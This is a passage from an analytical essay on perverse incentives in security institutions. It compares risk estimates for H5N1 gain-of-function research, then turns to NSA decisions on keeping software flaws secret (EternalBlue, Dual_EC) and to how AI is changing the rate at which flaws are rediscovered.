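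The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and which mutations health agencies should look for in birds. CDC scientists later said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of these mutations there, and had also used the mutations to assess another bird flu virus, H7N9.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, doubted that such research made anyone safer. A mutation can have different effects in different viruses. One mutation well known as a warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it more dangerous or transmissible. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so nobody could check whether the list of mutations improved predictions. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby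 thought the research should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as surveillance or better vaccines, rather than with doing nothing.

### Two estimates of the same risk

They also estimated the danger by multiplying probabilities. US laboratories that handled tightly controlled pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. Simple models put the chance of an infected worker starting a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 percent. The annual chance that one laboratory would cause a pandemic was therefore between

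0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

and

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent.

To estimate the number of deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had. It might kill 60 percent of those infected, like H5N1 in confirmed cases, or only 1 percent if it had become much weaker. This gives between

7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01 = about 17 million deaths

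and

7 billion × 0.38 × 0.60 = about 1.6 billion deaths.

The paper gives this range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the low figure appears to be an error. The paper's final estimate is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work, and the lower end of that estimate requires a low figure of about 17 million.

The expected toll is an average over many years with no deaths and a very few with millions. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 1 percent at the lower probability and about 10 percent at the higher.

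Lipsitch and Inglesby made a second calculation from the record of NIAID's own laboratories, where workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. By this measure, each year of full-time work carried a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They warned that their figures might be too high, because laboratories doing these experiments usually take extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. The figures might also be too low, because they came from American laboratories and some countries have weaker standards.

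Fouchier replied that the risk in his own laboratory was negligible. None of the reported American infections involved a virus, so he started with an infection rate below one in 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten because his staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and handled animals in pairs. He then assumed that vaccination was 65 percent effective and prompt antiviral treatment 80 percent effective, which lowered the rate to below one in 10 million.

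He then reduced the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by two because the virus spread less well than ordinary human influenza. He concluded that, with ten workers, an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

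| Per year of full-time work | 2014 estimate | Fouchier's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worker catches the virus | About 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | Below 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
| Chance of both | 0.05 to 0.6 percent | Below about 3 in a trillion |

The two results differ by a factor of about two billion. Fouchier's choice of accident record accounts for a factor of about 700, and vaccination and drugs account for another 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from the four round numbers he chose for his precautions and for the virus's weaker spread. He had some reason for each, but acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the laboratory's precautions reduced the risk.

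In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary and argued that a record with no viral infections does not show that the rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, only slightly lower than the 0.2 percent they had started with. Many of the people counted in Fouchier's 70,000 worker-years had permission to enter a laboratory but may have spent little time there.

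They thought he had counted some precautions twice, since workers in the original accident records often had vaccines and drugs as well. Clinical data suggested that vaccination and treatment would make a patient five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

Their best objection is that some accidents bypass several precautions at once. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff do not protect the people who receive such a package, and nobody goes into quarantine after an unnoticed exposure. Suppose that 1 percent of infections go unnoticed and that 5 percent of those spread. The overall chance of spread is then at least 0.05 percent, 200 times Fouchier's lower figure, however well his precautions work the rest of the time.

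For this reason, 33 billion years is not a believable estimate. But the 2014 figures may also be far too high for a laboratory like his, because they come from the records of ordinary level 3 laboratories, most of which did not keep the virus in sealed cabinets. The available data are not enough to determine where the true risk lies between these estimates.

The two sides also disagreed about what the ferret experiments showed. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and might be less deadly. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that, if so, the experiments were also a poor guide to which viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of such experiments produce a virus that is dangerous to humans, the risk falls by three quarters but remains very high, and health agencies that rely on the results will focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

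Both sides had some interest in the answer. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health funded his research, and that he held a patent on a method for making influenza viruses. Inglesby worked at a centre for health security, which has more to do when people worry about biological risks. These interests support Lipsitch and Inglesby's proposal that people with no stake in the outcome should direct the risk assessment, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong. The proposal applies equally to researchers who create harmful abilities in AI systems in order to measure them.

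### The origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city that has a major coronavirus laboratory and that, at the time, also had markets selling live wild animals. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided the information the group requested.

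US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the Covid-19 virus. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. The FBI and the Department of Energy had already reached the same conclusion, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured a natural origin in an assessment released in 2023. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) treats a leak as the origin, but it is a political statement rather than a new intelligence assessment. The release of diaries by Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIAID, revived the argument in July 2026, as Carlson reported in *Animal spillover?* (2026).

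If the virus came from a laboratory, research meant to prevent pandemics may have caused one that killed millions of people. While the virus's origin remains unresolved, the pandemic cannot count as evidence for or against the safety of such research.

### When defence looks like attack

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows countries to keep pathogens for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An outsider may find it hard to tell protective work from weapons work. Scientists have to make an anthrax aerosol whether they are testing a vaccine against inhaled anthrax or building an anthrax weapon.

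The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was doing the same. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that US intelligence had encouraged the belief by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme.

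This is decent evidence that some Soviet scientists sincerely feared American work, but much weaker evidence that the fear drove Soviet policy. Alibek was a defector describing his own past, and officials who wanted to keep the programme had reason to encourage the fear whether or not they shared it. The programme also began decades before the convention. At most, suspicion of the United States made the programme easier to continue.

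In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to ProPublica, the leak persuaded the United States to strengthen its defences, and Ivins was among the first scientists hired to develop new vaccines.

The United States later gave other countries more reason for suspicion. A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, and planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. American officials said the work was defensive, and it may well have been, but they would probably have been alarmed to discover the same projects in Russia or Iran.

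### What biodefence delivered

The threat of biological attack also led governments to fund work that saved lives. Canadian government scientists developed an Ebola vaccine with help from Canadian and American biodefence funding. In a 2015 trial in Guinea, nobody who received the vaccine without delay developed Ebola ten or more days after vaccination. In a later trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about 35 percent of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with about 50 percent of those given an older one. US biodefence agencies had supported both new treatments.

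The United States also paid to develop a safer smallpox vaccine because it feared that someone might use smallpox as a weapon. When mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022, Americans received more than a million doses of the vaccine, and later studies found that two doses prevented at least about two thirds of cases. But a smallpox drug from the same effort did not help mpox patients recover faster in trials published from 2024 onward.

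Detection has had mixed results. Before the anthrax letters were mailed, the government had set up a network of laboratories, which tested more than 120,000 samples in the last three months of 2001, according to the Department of Justice. BioWatch, a system of air samplers that began operating in American cities in 2003, produced dozens of false alarms in its early years and has never detected an attack.

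These successes are good evidence for holding dangerous pathogens under strict control, since researchers could hardly have tested the Ebola vaccine without Ebola. None of these products required enhancing a pathogen, so they are not evidence for doing that. Governments might also have got more from spending the same money on ordinary public health. But Ebola vaccines had attracted little commercial interest before the large epidemic of 2014, so probably nobody would have funded this work without the fear of an attack.

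### Handling or incentive?

The expected harm from accidents depends on the number of laboratories that hold a pathogen, the chance that each one releases it, and the damage a release would do. In symbols,

expected harm = N × r × c

A perverse incentive can increase any of the three. It might lead a government to open more laboratories than it needs, which raises N, or lead managers to tolerate carelessness, which raises r. It might also reward scientists for making viruses more dangerous, which raises c. But all three are above zero wherever a laboratory holds pathogens, whatever its incentives.

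Clinical laboratories provide a rough comparison. They handle pathogens because patients are ill, and they have no research programme that needs the disease to continue. Dhawan and colleagues attributed 227 infections and five deaths to clinical laboratories, and 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories. We can't compare the rates without knowing how many people worked in each, but the figures do show that infections are common even without that incentive.

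There is little sign that biodefence institutions have tolerated leaks because leaks benefit them, so the case for an effect on r is weak. An effect on N is more plausible. If the chance of an accident at each laboratory stayed the same, the growth from 415 to 1,362 registered laboratories would have more than tripled the expected number of accidents. But only the added risk from laboratories the country did not need would count as harm from the incentive, and nobody has shown how many of those there were. As for c, scientists win grants and recognition for striking results, such as an airborne H5N1 virus, but most scientists have that incentive, including those who work on harmless subjects.

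The incentive is easier to see in what governments buy. The company whose anthrax vaccine was failing in 2001 later became Emergent BioSolutions. In March 2021, Hamby and Stolberg of The New York Times reported that its anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half the annual budget of the US emergency stockpile for most of the previous decade. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile was short of masks. Criticism of these purchases relies partly on hindsight, since someone had used anthrax as a weapon and officials could not know which danger would come next. But the company did profit from the fear of anthrax and lobbied hard to protect its sales, and the likely harm was a shortage of protection against other dangers.

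## Keeping software flaws secret in order to use them

A software flaw is already present in every computer that runs the program, including those an agency is supposed to protect, whereas a laboratory has to obtain a pathogen before it can endanger anyone with it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, points out that these tasks seldom conflicted during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union used its own equipment and breaking into it put no American company at risk. Today a foreign ministry, an American hospital and the Pentagon may all run the same version of Windows. If the NSA finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to Microsoft, it can tell the company, whose update will protect the hospital but also stop the NSA from using the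 flaw against the ministry. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to read the ministry's files, which leaves the hospital open to anyone else who finds it.

The more people use a piece of software, the more useful a flaw in it is to spies, and the more dangerous it is to leave unfixed. The NSA gets much of the benefit of keeping the flaw secret because it mainly produces intelligence. An attack that uses the flaw would mostly harm hospitals and companies, whose losses don't come out of the NSA's budget.

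### How the US government decides

Until 2010 the NSA's director alone decided whether to keep a flaw secret. The government then set up the vulnerabilities equities process (an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome), but hardly anyone used it for the first few years. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the NSA kept reviewing the flaws it held itself, and the other agencies did not take part as the rules required. In January 2014 President Obama moved the decisions to the White House.

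The public learned of the process that April, after researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The government denied this, and revealed the process to support its claim that it would have disclosed such a flaw. A lawsuit led to the release of a redacted version of the 2010 rules. The White House then published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which gives priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

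The process starts when an agency or one of its contractors learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known. The agency sends a description to the secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who have five days to declare a stake. Those with a stake try to agree. If they fail, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it again each year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it.

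The 2017 charter named ten agencies as members of the board: Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. Healey places Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security on the defensive side, although Homeland Security also has law enforcement agencies that may want to use flaws. The agencies that hack do not have an obvious majority by membership, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public has no idea how often those agencies outvote the others.

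Michael Daniel, who chaired the board under Obama, published nine questions its members ask. The questions cover how widely people use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get that intelligence another way. Members also ask whether they would notice someone else exploiting the flaw, and whether they could use it briefly and then disclose it. The 2017 charter added commercial interests and relations with other countries to the considerations.

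These are sensible questions, but some have no reliable answers. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even a software maker struggles to judge the risk from a flaw. It may know its direct customers, but not how many other companies have built its code into medical devices or banking machines.

The process also exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a similar understanding, although the agency must report each exclusion to the board's chair. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a mass shooter in San Bernardino, and Apple never learned how it worked. Healey thinks the FBI should have told Apple, and describes such arrangements as loopholes that break no rule but defeat the president's intent. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist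 on secrecy, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have.

The NSA runs the secretariat, so it keeps the records of a process in which it also submits flaws and takes part in the decision. This probably matters less than it seems to, since the secretariat has no power to decide. A greater weakness is that the board can consider only what agencies send it, and outsiders can't check whether an agency sent everything. The 2017 charter put the president's cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the board, but the administration eliminated that post the next year, according to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College. President Biden later appointed officials with similar duties.

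### What the published figures can show

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9 percent included flaws that the products' makers had fixed before the agency could report them. The percentage also doesn't account for how dangerous each flaw is, so an agency could reach 91 percent by disclosing 91 minor flaws out of 100 and keeping the nine most dangerous ones.

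The government has since released one set of actual numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 29 new ones and ten that the board had decided to keep in earlier years. The law also requires the office to report how many of the disclosed flaws have since been fixed, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Zero Day found that the office should have published similar reports going back to 2018 but has not.

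The document doesn't say how many flaws the government kept secret. If the 91 percent figure still held, the 29 new disclosures would imply that the government found about 32 new flaws and kept three secret. If it disclosed only half of what it found, it kept 29 secret.

Healey estimated from interviews and official statements that the government had kept only a handful of new flaws a year since 2014 and held a few dozen in total. When he asked an audience at the Defcon hacker conference in 2016 to guess the size of the NSA's stockpile, most hands went up for hundreds and none for dozens, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016).

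Before 2014, the NSA decided alone which flaws to keep secret, and Healey estimated that it kept dozens a year. In 2014 other agencies gained a say, and the NSA apparently kept far fewer, although it presumably wanted intelligence as much as before. That suggests its incentive had affected what it did. This comparison is close to the test Niskanen proposed, which compares an agency with itself at different times. It is imperfect because Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had also put the NSA under heavy public pressure.

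The figures are also hard to reconcile. If two dozen flaws a year were 9 percent of what the NSA found, it was finding about 270 a year and disclosing about 240, six times as many as the whole government disclosed in 2023. The NSA may have counted many minor flaws that never reached the board, or agencies may now buy more of their flaws under agreements that exempt the flaws from review. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether either explanation is correct.

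### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Keeping a flaw would be much safer if nobody else could find it. Officials call such a flaw NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Suppose that others find a given flaw with probability r in any year. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is (1 − r)^t, so the chance that somebody has is

1 − (1 − r)^t

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits and estimated that other people rediscover 5.7 percent of flaws within a year. In the same year Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and two colleagues at Harvard studied more than 4,300 publicly disclosed flaws and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent, as Schneier reports in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*.

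The annual rediscovery rate, r, affects how much damage the government should be willing to risk. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth $50 million a year and any rediscovery leads to an attack. Keeping the flaw secret for another year is then worthwhile only if the attack would cost less than $50 million divided by r.

| Yearly rate of rediscovery | Chance that someone has found it after five years | Largest attack worth risking for one more year |
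|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent (RAND) | 25 percent | $877 million |
| 15 percent (Harvard, low) | 56 percent | $333 million |
| 20 percent (Harvard, high) | 67 percent | $250 million |

A software flaw can realistically stay secret for five years. Zero Day reports that the flaws in RAND's collection generally lasted about seven years before someone disclosed them or the maker accidentally removed them in a new version.

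The Harvard estimate may be too high for the flaws that spies use. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) found errors that led to a partial retraction, and argued that even the remaining 15 percent could not be right. It attributed the high figure to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. If many people run similar fuzzers on the same browser, they will find the same flaws, but that is weak evidence of how often people will independently find a subtle flaw that took an expert months to find. NSA staff similarly claim to use whole classes of flaws unknown to outside researchers. Schneier answers that the leaked NSA flaws do not look consistently different from those that researchers find.

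RAND's estimate is probably too low for a different reason. RAND compared a private collection of flaws with flaws that later became public, so it could not count any that a Russian or Chinese agency had also found and kept secret. Such a discovery would be much worse for the American public than one by a researcher who reports the flaw.

The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. If others found half of all flaws at a rate of 30 percent a year and the other half at 10 percent, the average rate would be 20 percent. But they would find only 62 percent of the flaws in five years, not the 67 percent the formula gives, because the flaws that remain after the first year would mostly be the harder ones.

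Even at RAND's rate, a government with 50 secret flaws should expect others to find about three of them each year, and there is a 95 percent chance that others will find at least one. Schneier proposed keeping a flaw secret for no more than six months, extendable once by another six months in exceptional cases. Over six months, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw is about 3 percent at RAND's rate and 11 percent at the highest Harvard rate.

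### EternalBlue

None of these rates includes theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. The first batch contained 15 exploits, some for unknown flaws in security products that protect American companies. The exploits dated from 2013, so they never went through the White House process. Healey concluded that the NSA almost certainly should have disclosed them.

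The most damaging of the stolen tools was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report that Schneier cites. A former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and NSA staff worried about what would happen if others got hold of it. When the NSA realised that the Shadow Brokers had it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April.

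In May someone used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The British government estimated that it cost the National Health Service about £92 million, and the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. In June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

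These sums do not measure the harm from the NSA's secrecy. North Korea and Russia chose to attack, and might have used other flaws. WannaCry hit only computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. NotPetya could infect even computers that had the fix, because it also spread using stolen passwords.

But an earlier disclosure would probably have helped. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the update instead of two months. Microsoft also still supported Windows XP in 2012, though not by 2017, and would have routinely fixed the flaw there too. The benefit of fixing XP might have been modest, since most of the infected computers ran the newer Windows 7.

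The NSA bore only a small part of these losses, so L in the earlier model was low, partly because the agency did not publicly confirm that EternalBlue was its own. An agency that had to pay even a tenth of the damage from NotPetya would have owed $1 billion, and would presumably have thought harder about keeping the flaw secret for a sixth year.

### Thefts by insiders

In 2016 a CIA employee stole many of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. Exploits were also stolen from Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that develops them for the United States and its allies. Peter Williams, who was Trenchant's general manager, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government, and had received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency.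 In February 2026 a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

Prosecutors valued L3Harris's loss at $35 million, roughly what the secrets were worth to the company. The loss to people whose phones and computers had the flaws is unknown and could be far greater.

In March 2026 Google's security researchers described Coruna, a toolkit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. They had seen a customer of a surveillance company use parts of it in early 2025. Later that year Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and then criminals in China used it to steal cryptocurrency. Two former employees of L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Neither the company nor the US government has confirmed this, and nobody has shown publicly that Coruna contained the components Williams sold. The toolkit did not work on iPhones with Apple's latest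 software, so here too it endangered people who had not updated.

Theft changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that a flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery each year and that thieves have a separate 5 percent chance of stealing it. The chance that someone else has it after five years is

1 − (0.943 × 0.95)^5 = 0.42

or 42 percent, compared with 25 percent without theft. The 5 percent is only an assumption, but the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant all suffered serious thefts within about ten years. A thief can also take the whole collection at once, whereas researchers find flaws one at a time.

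### A weakened standard

In all of these cases the software's maker had introduced the flaw by mistake, but the NSA itself appears to have created the weakness in Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, approved Dual_EC in 2006 after the NSA promoted it. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on such standards, because the NSA employs many of the government's best cryptographers.

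The standard included fixed numbers supplied by the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a secret key that would let them predict the method's output and so read messages that relied on it. Documents Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had done this deliberately. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

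Someone other than the NSA may have exploited Dual_EC, although it had looked like the ideal NOBUS weakness because nobody could exploit it without the secret key. In 2015 the American company Juniper found that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC, and that in 2012 someone had replaced one of its fixed numbers, apparently with one whose key the intruder held. The intruder could then have read the private traffic of Juniper's customers without needing the NSA's key.

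Dual_EC is the case here closest to Tilly's racketeer, who creates the danger and sells protection against it. The NSA's defensive role allowed it to help write the standard, and it apparently used that position to serve its offensive role. This also damaged its defensive role, since companies and foreign governments now had reason to doubt the NSA's advice on encryption even when it was good.

### The case for keeping some flaws

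The agencies have a serious case, because many of the people they spy on are dangerous and a secret flaw may be the only way to read their messages. Where encryption blocks the police, breaking into one suspect's phone also harms everyone else less than weakening encryption for all users, as Dual_EC did. Obama's review group, which criticized the NSA, still accepted that the government might briefly use a zero-day for urgent intelligence.

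They can also point to disclosures that meant giving up valuable flaws. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft. The flaw would have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and disguise malicious programs as genuine Microsoft software, according to the Atlantic Council's *Loomis and Scott in Lawfare* (2021). It would have been extremely useful to the NSA. Daniel has said that people imagine huge stockpiles and that the reality is "just not nearly as stark", according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*.

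Some critics think the process discloses too much. The same article quotes Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart GCHQ, who called the process "broken". They worried partly that disclosing a flaw can expose past operations, because a target who learns of the flaw can search old records for signs that someone used it.

If the United States disclosed every flaw it found, it would lose a source of intelligence that rival governments would keep, since they do not disclose all of theirs. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could give its intelligence services early access to them. Kenway and Garcia (2021) mention in *To Patch or Not to Patch* that hackers based in China used a zero-day in Microsoft's email servers to infect hundreds of thousands of systems.

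This is a good argument against disclosing every flaw, but a weaker one for keeping any particular flaw secret. If the United States discloses a flaw that a rival has also found, it takes that flaw away from the rival. It also gains more from the fix than most countries do, because it has more computers to protect. Kenway and Garcia still support having such a process, but they complain that it lacks accountability, transparency and public trust.

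The low estimates of the stockpile also depend on a policy that a president can change. The law requires reports to Congress but not disclosure of the flaws. The Trump administration promised more offensive hacking when it took office in 2025, and Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the government keeping flaws secret by default and disclosing them only when it had a reason to.

### What AI does to the rate

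The agencies' case is strongest when r is low. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) reported that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. *AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. Spies value such flaws, so r may be rising fastest for the ones they most want to keep.

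Suppose AI lets the world do ten years' worth of searching in one. Applied to RAND's old rate, this raises the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year to 1 − 0.943^10, or 44 percent, and within five years to 95 percent. For a flaw that yields $50 million of intelligence a year, the largest attack worth risking falls from $877 million to about $113 million. The factor of ten is illustrative, and the increase will be smaller for flaws that are as hard for AI models to spot as for people.

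There is some evidence that older tools can find many of the same software flaws as the newest AI models. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that a great many devices use to transfer data. He ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos on its 178,000 lines of code and concluded that the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The newsletter also reports that one of the model's celebrated discoveries was a flaw already listed in its training data. Curl is only one program, and people had already searched it unusually thoroughly, so a better model had little left to find. But if the result holds more widely, a government that gets the newest model first can't assume that others are unable to find the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work that finds such AI capabilities emerging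 in both the United States and China.

Rediscovery by a software maker has a very different effect from rediscovery by an enemy, because the maker can fix the flaw. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that governments may run short of flaws to exploit if companies use AI to search their own code continuously. The public would be safer, but each remaining flaw would be more useful to an agency that had one, giving the agency more reason to keep it secret. Agencies that lost access might press for weaker encryption instead.

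For now, finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's models to look for flaws in other people's software, had at one count reported 2,300 flaws in open-source projects, of which 421 were known to have a fix. Attackers can still use a flaw that the maker knows about but has not yet fixed.

Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of software flaws means the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive use. Their view carries weight because Daniel ran the process and Healey had called it "a good process for a critical function" ten years earlier. The existing rules would be hard to follow at that volume. If agencies submitted 2,300 flaws a year, the board would have to consider about nine every working day, with up to ten departments commenting on each. Yearly reviews of the flaws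 kept secret would also be too infrequent if others had a 44 percent chance of finding each one before its next review.

The US government has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies can share information about flaws that advanced AI models discover. The White House set it up under an executive order on AI, and the Treasury helps manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. By September the government had narrowed the plan, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

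Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by getting fixes to people sooner. But it gives the government early knowledge of flaws it did not have to find or buy. If a company suspects the NSA might exploit a reported flaw before a fix is ready, it has good reason to report the flaw only to the software's maker.

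## Reporting on the threats that justify one's own budget

When the White House board decides whether the NSA may keep a software flaw secret, it relies largely on what the NSA reports about the flaw. Legislators who set the budgets of security agencies are in a similar position. Few people outside government can photograph a foreign missile base or intercept a terrorist's calls, so most of what legislators know about such threats comes from agencies that receive money to counter them. Secrecy laws stop outsiders from checking the evidence. (AI companies have a similar advantage when they warn about models they haven't released.)

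Later events may not show whether a warning was accurate either. If an agency warns of an attack and none comes, the danger may have been imaginary, or the agency may have prevented it. Mueller (2023), in *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state*, quotes the journalist James Fallows as saying that a politician who supports more counterterrorism measures "can never be proven 'wrong,'" because a year without attacks suggests that the measures worked and an attack suggests that the country needs more of them.

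### When a false alarm is the right choice

Even officials with nothing to gain should often warn of attacks that never happen. Suppose that failing to warn of a real attack costs the public M, and that a false alarm costs F. If the probability of an attack is p, staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Warning is therefore the better choice whenever

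p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. An official who warns at exactly that probability will raise a false alarm 99 times out of 100, even though each decision to warn was right.

A run of false alarms is weak evidence of exaggeration. If an official warns of 20 separate attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^20, or 82 percent. Even if each attack had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that none did would be 12 percent.

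An agency's warnings can stop serving the public when its own costs differ from the public's. Suppose a miss costs the public $99 billion and a false alarm costs it $1 billion, so the public is best served by warnings only when the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 100. The agency bears a tenth of the cost of a miss, through the blame described in the earlier model, but only a thousandth of the cost of a false alarm, because other people pay for the closed airports and extra guards. A miss therefore costs the agency $9.9 billion and a false alarm $1 million, so it does best to warn whenever the probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Warnings at probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 protect the agency at the public's expense. If false alarms bring in more money than they cost the agency, it does best to warn however low the probability.

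An agency with these incentives could still be honest by stating how likely a threat is, which would let the government apply its own threshold. Threat inflation often means omitting that probability. In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, the defence analyst Benjamin Friedman gives the example of someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches and tells them about skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. This person has not lied, but the beginners will have a badly exaggerated idea of the danger.

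Frequent false alarms also make warnings less informative. Suppose an attack comes in one year out of 100 and the agency always warns beforehand. If it also warns in 5 percent of quiet years, a warning raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to about 17 percent. If it warns in half of all quiet years, the probability rises only to about 2 percent. A government with a 1 percent threshold should still act on the weaker warning, so an agency can exaggerate a great deal before it makes sense to ignore its warnings.

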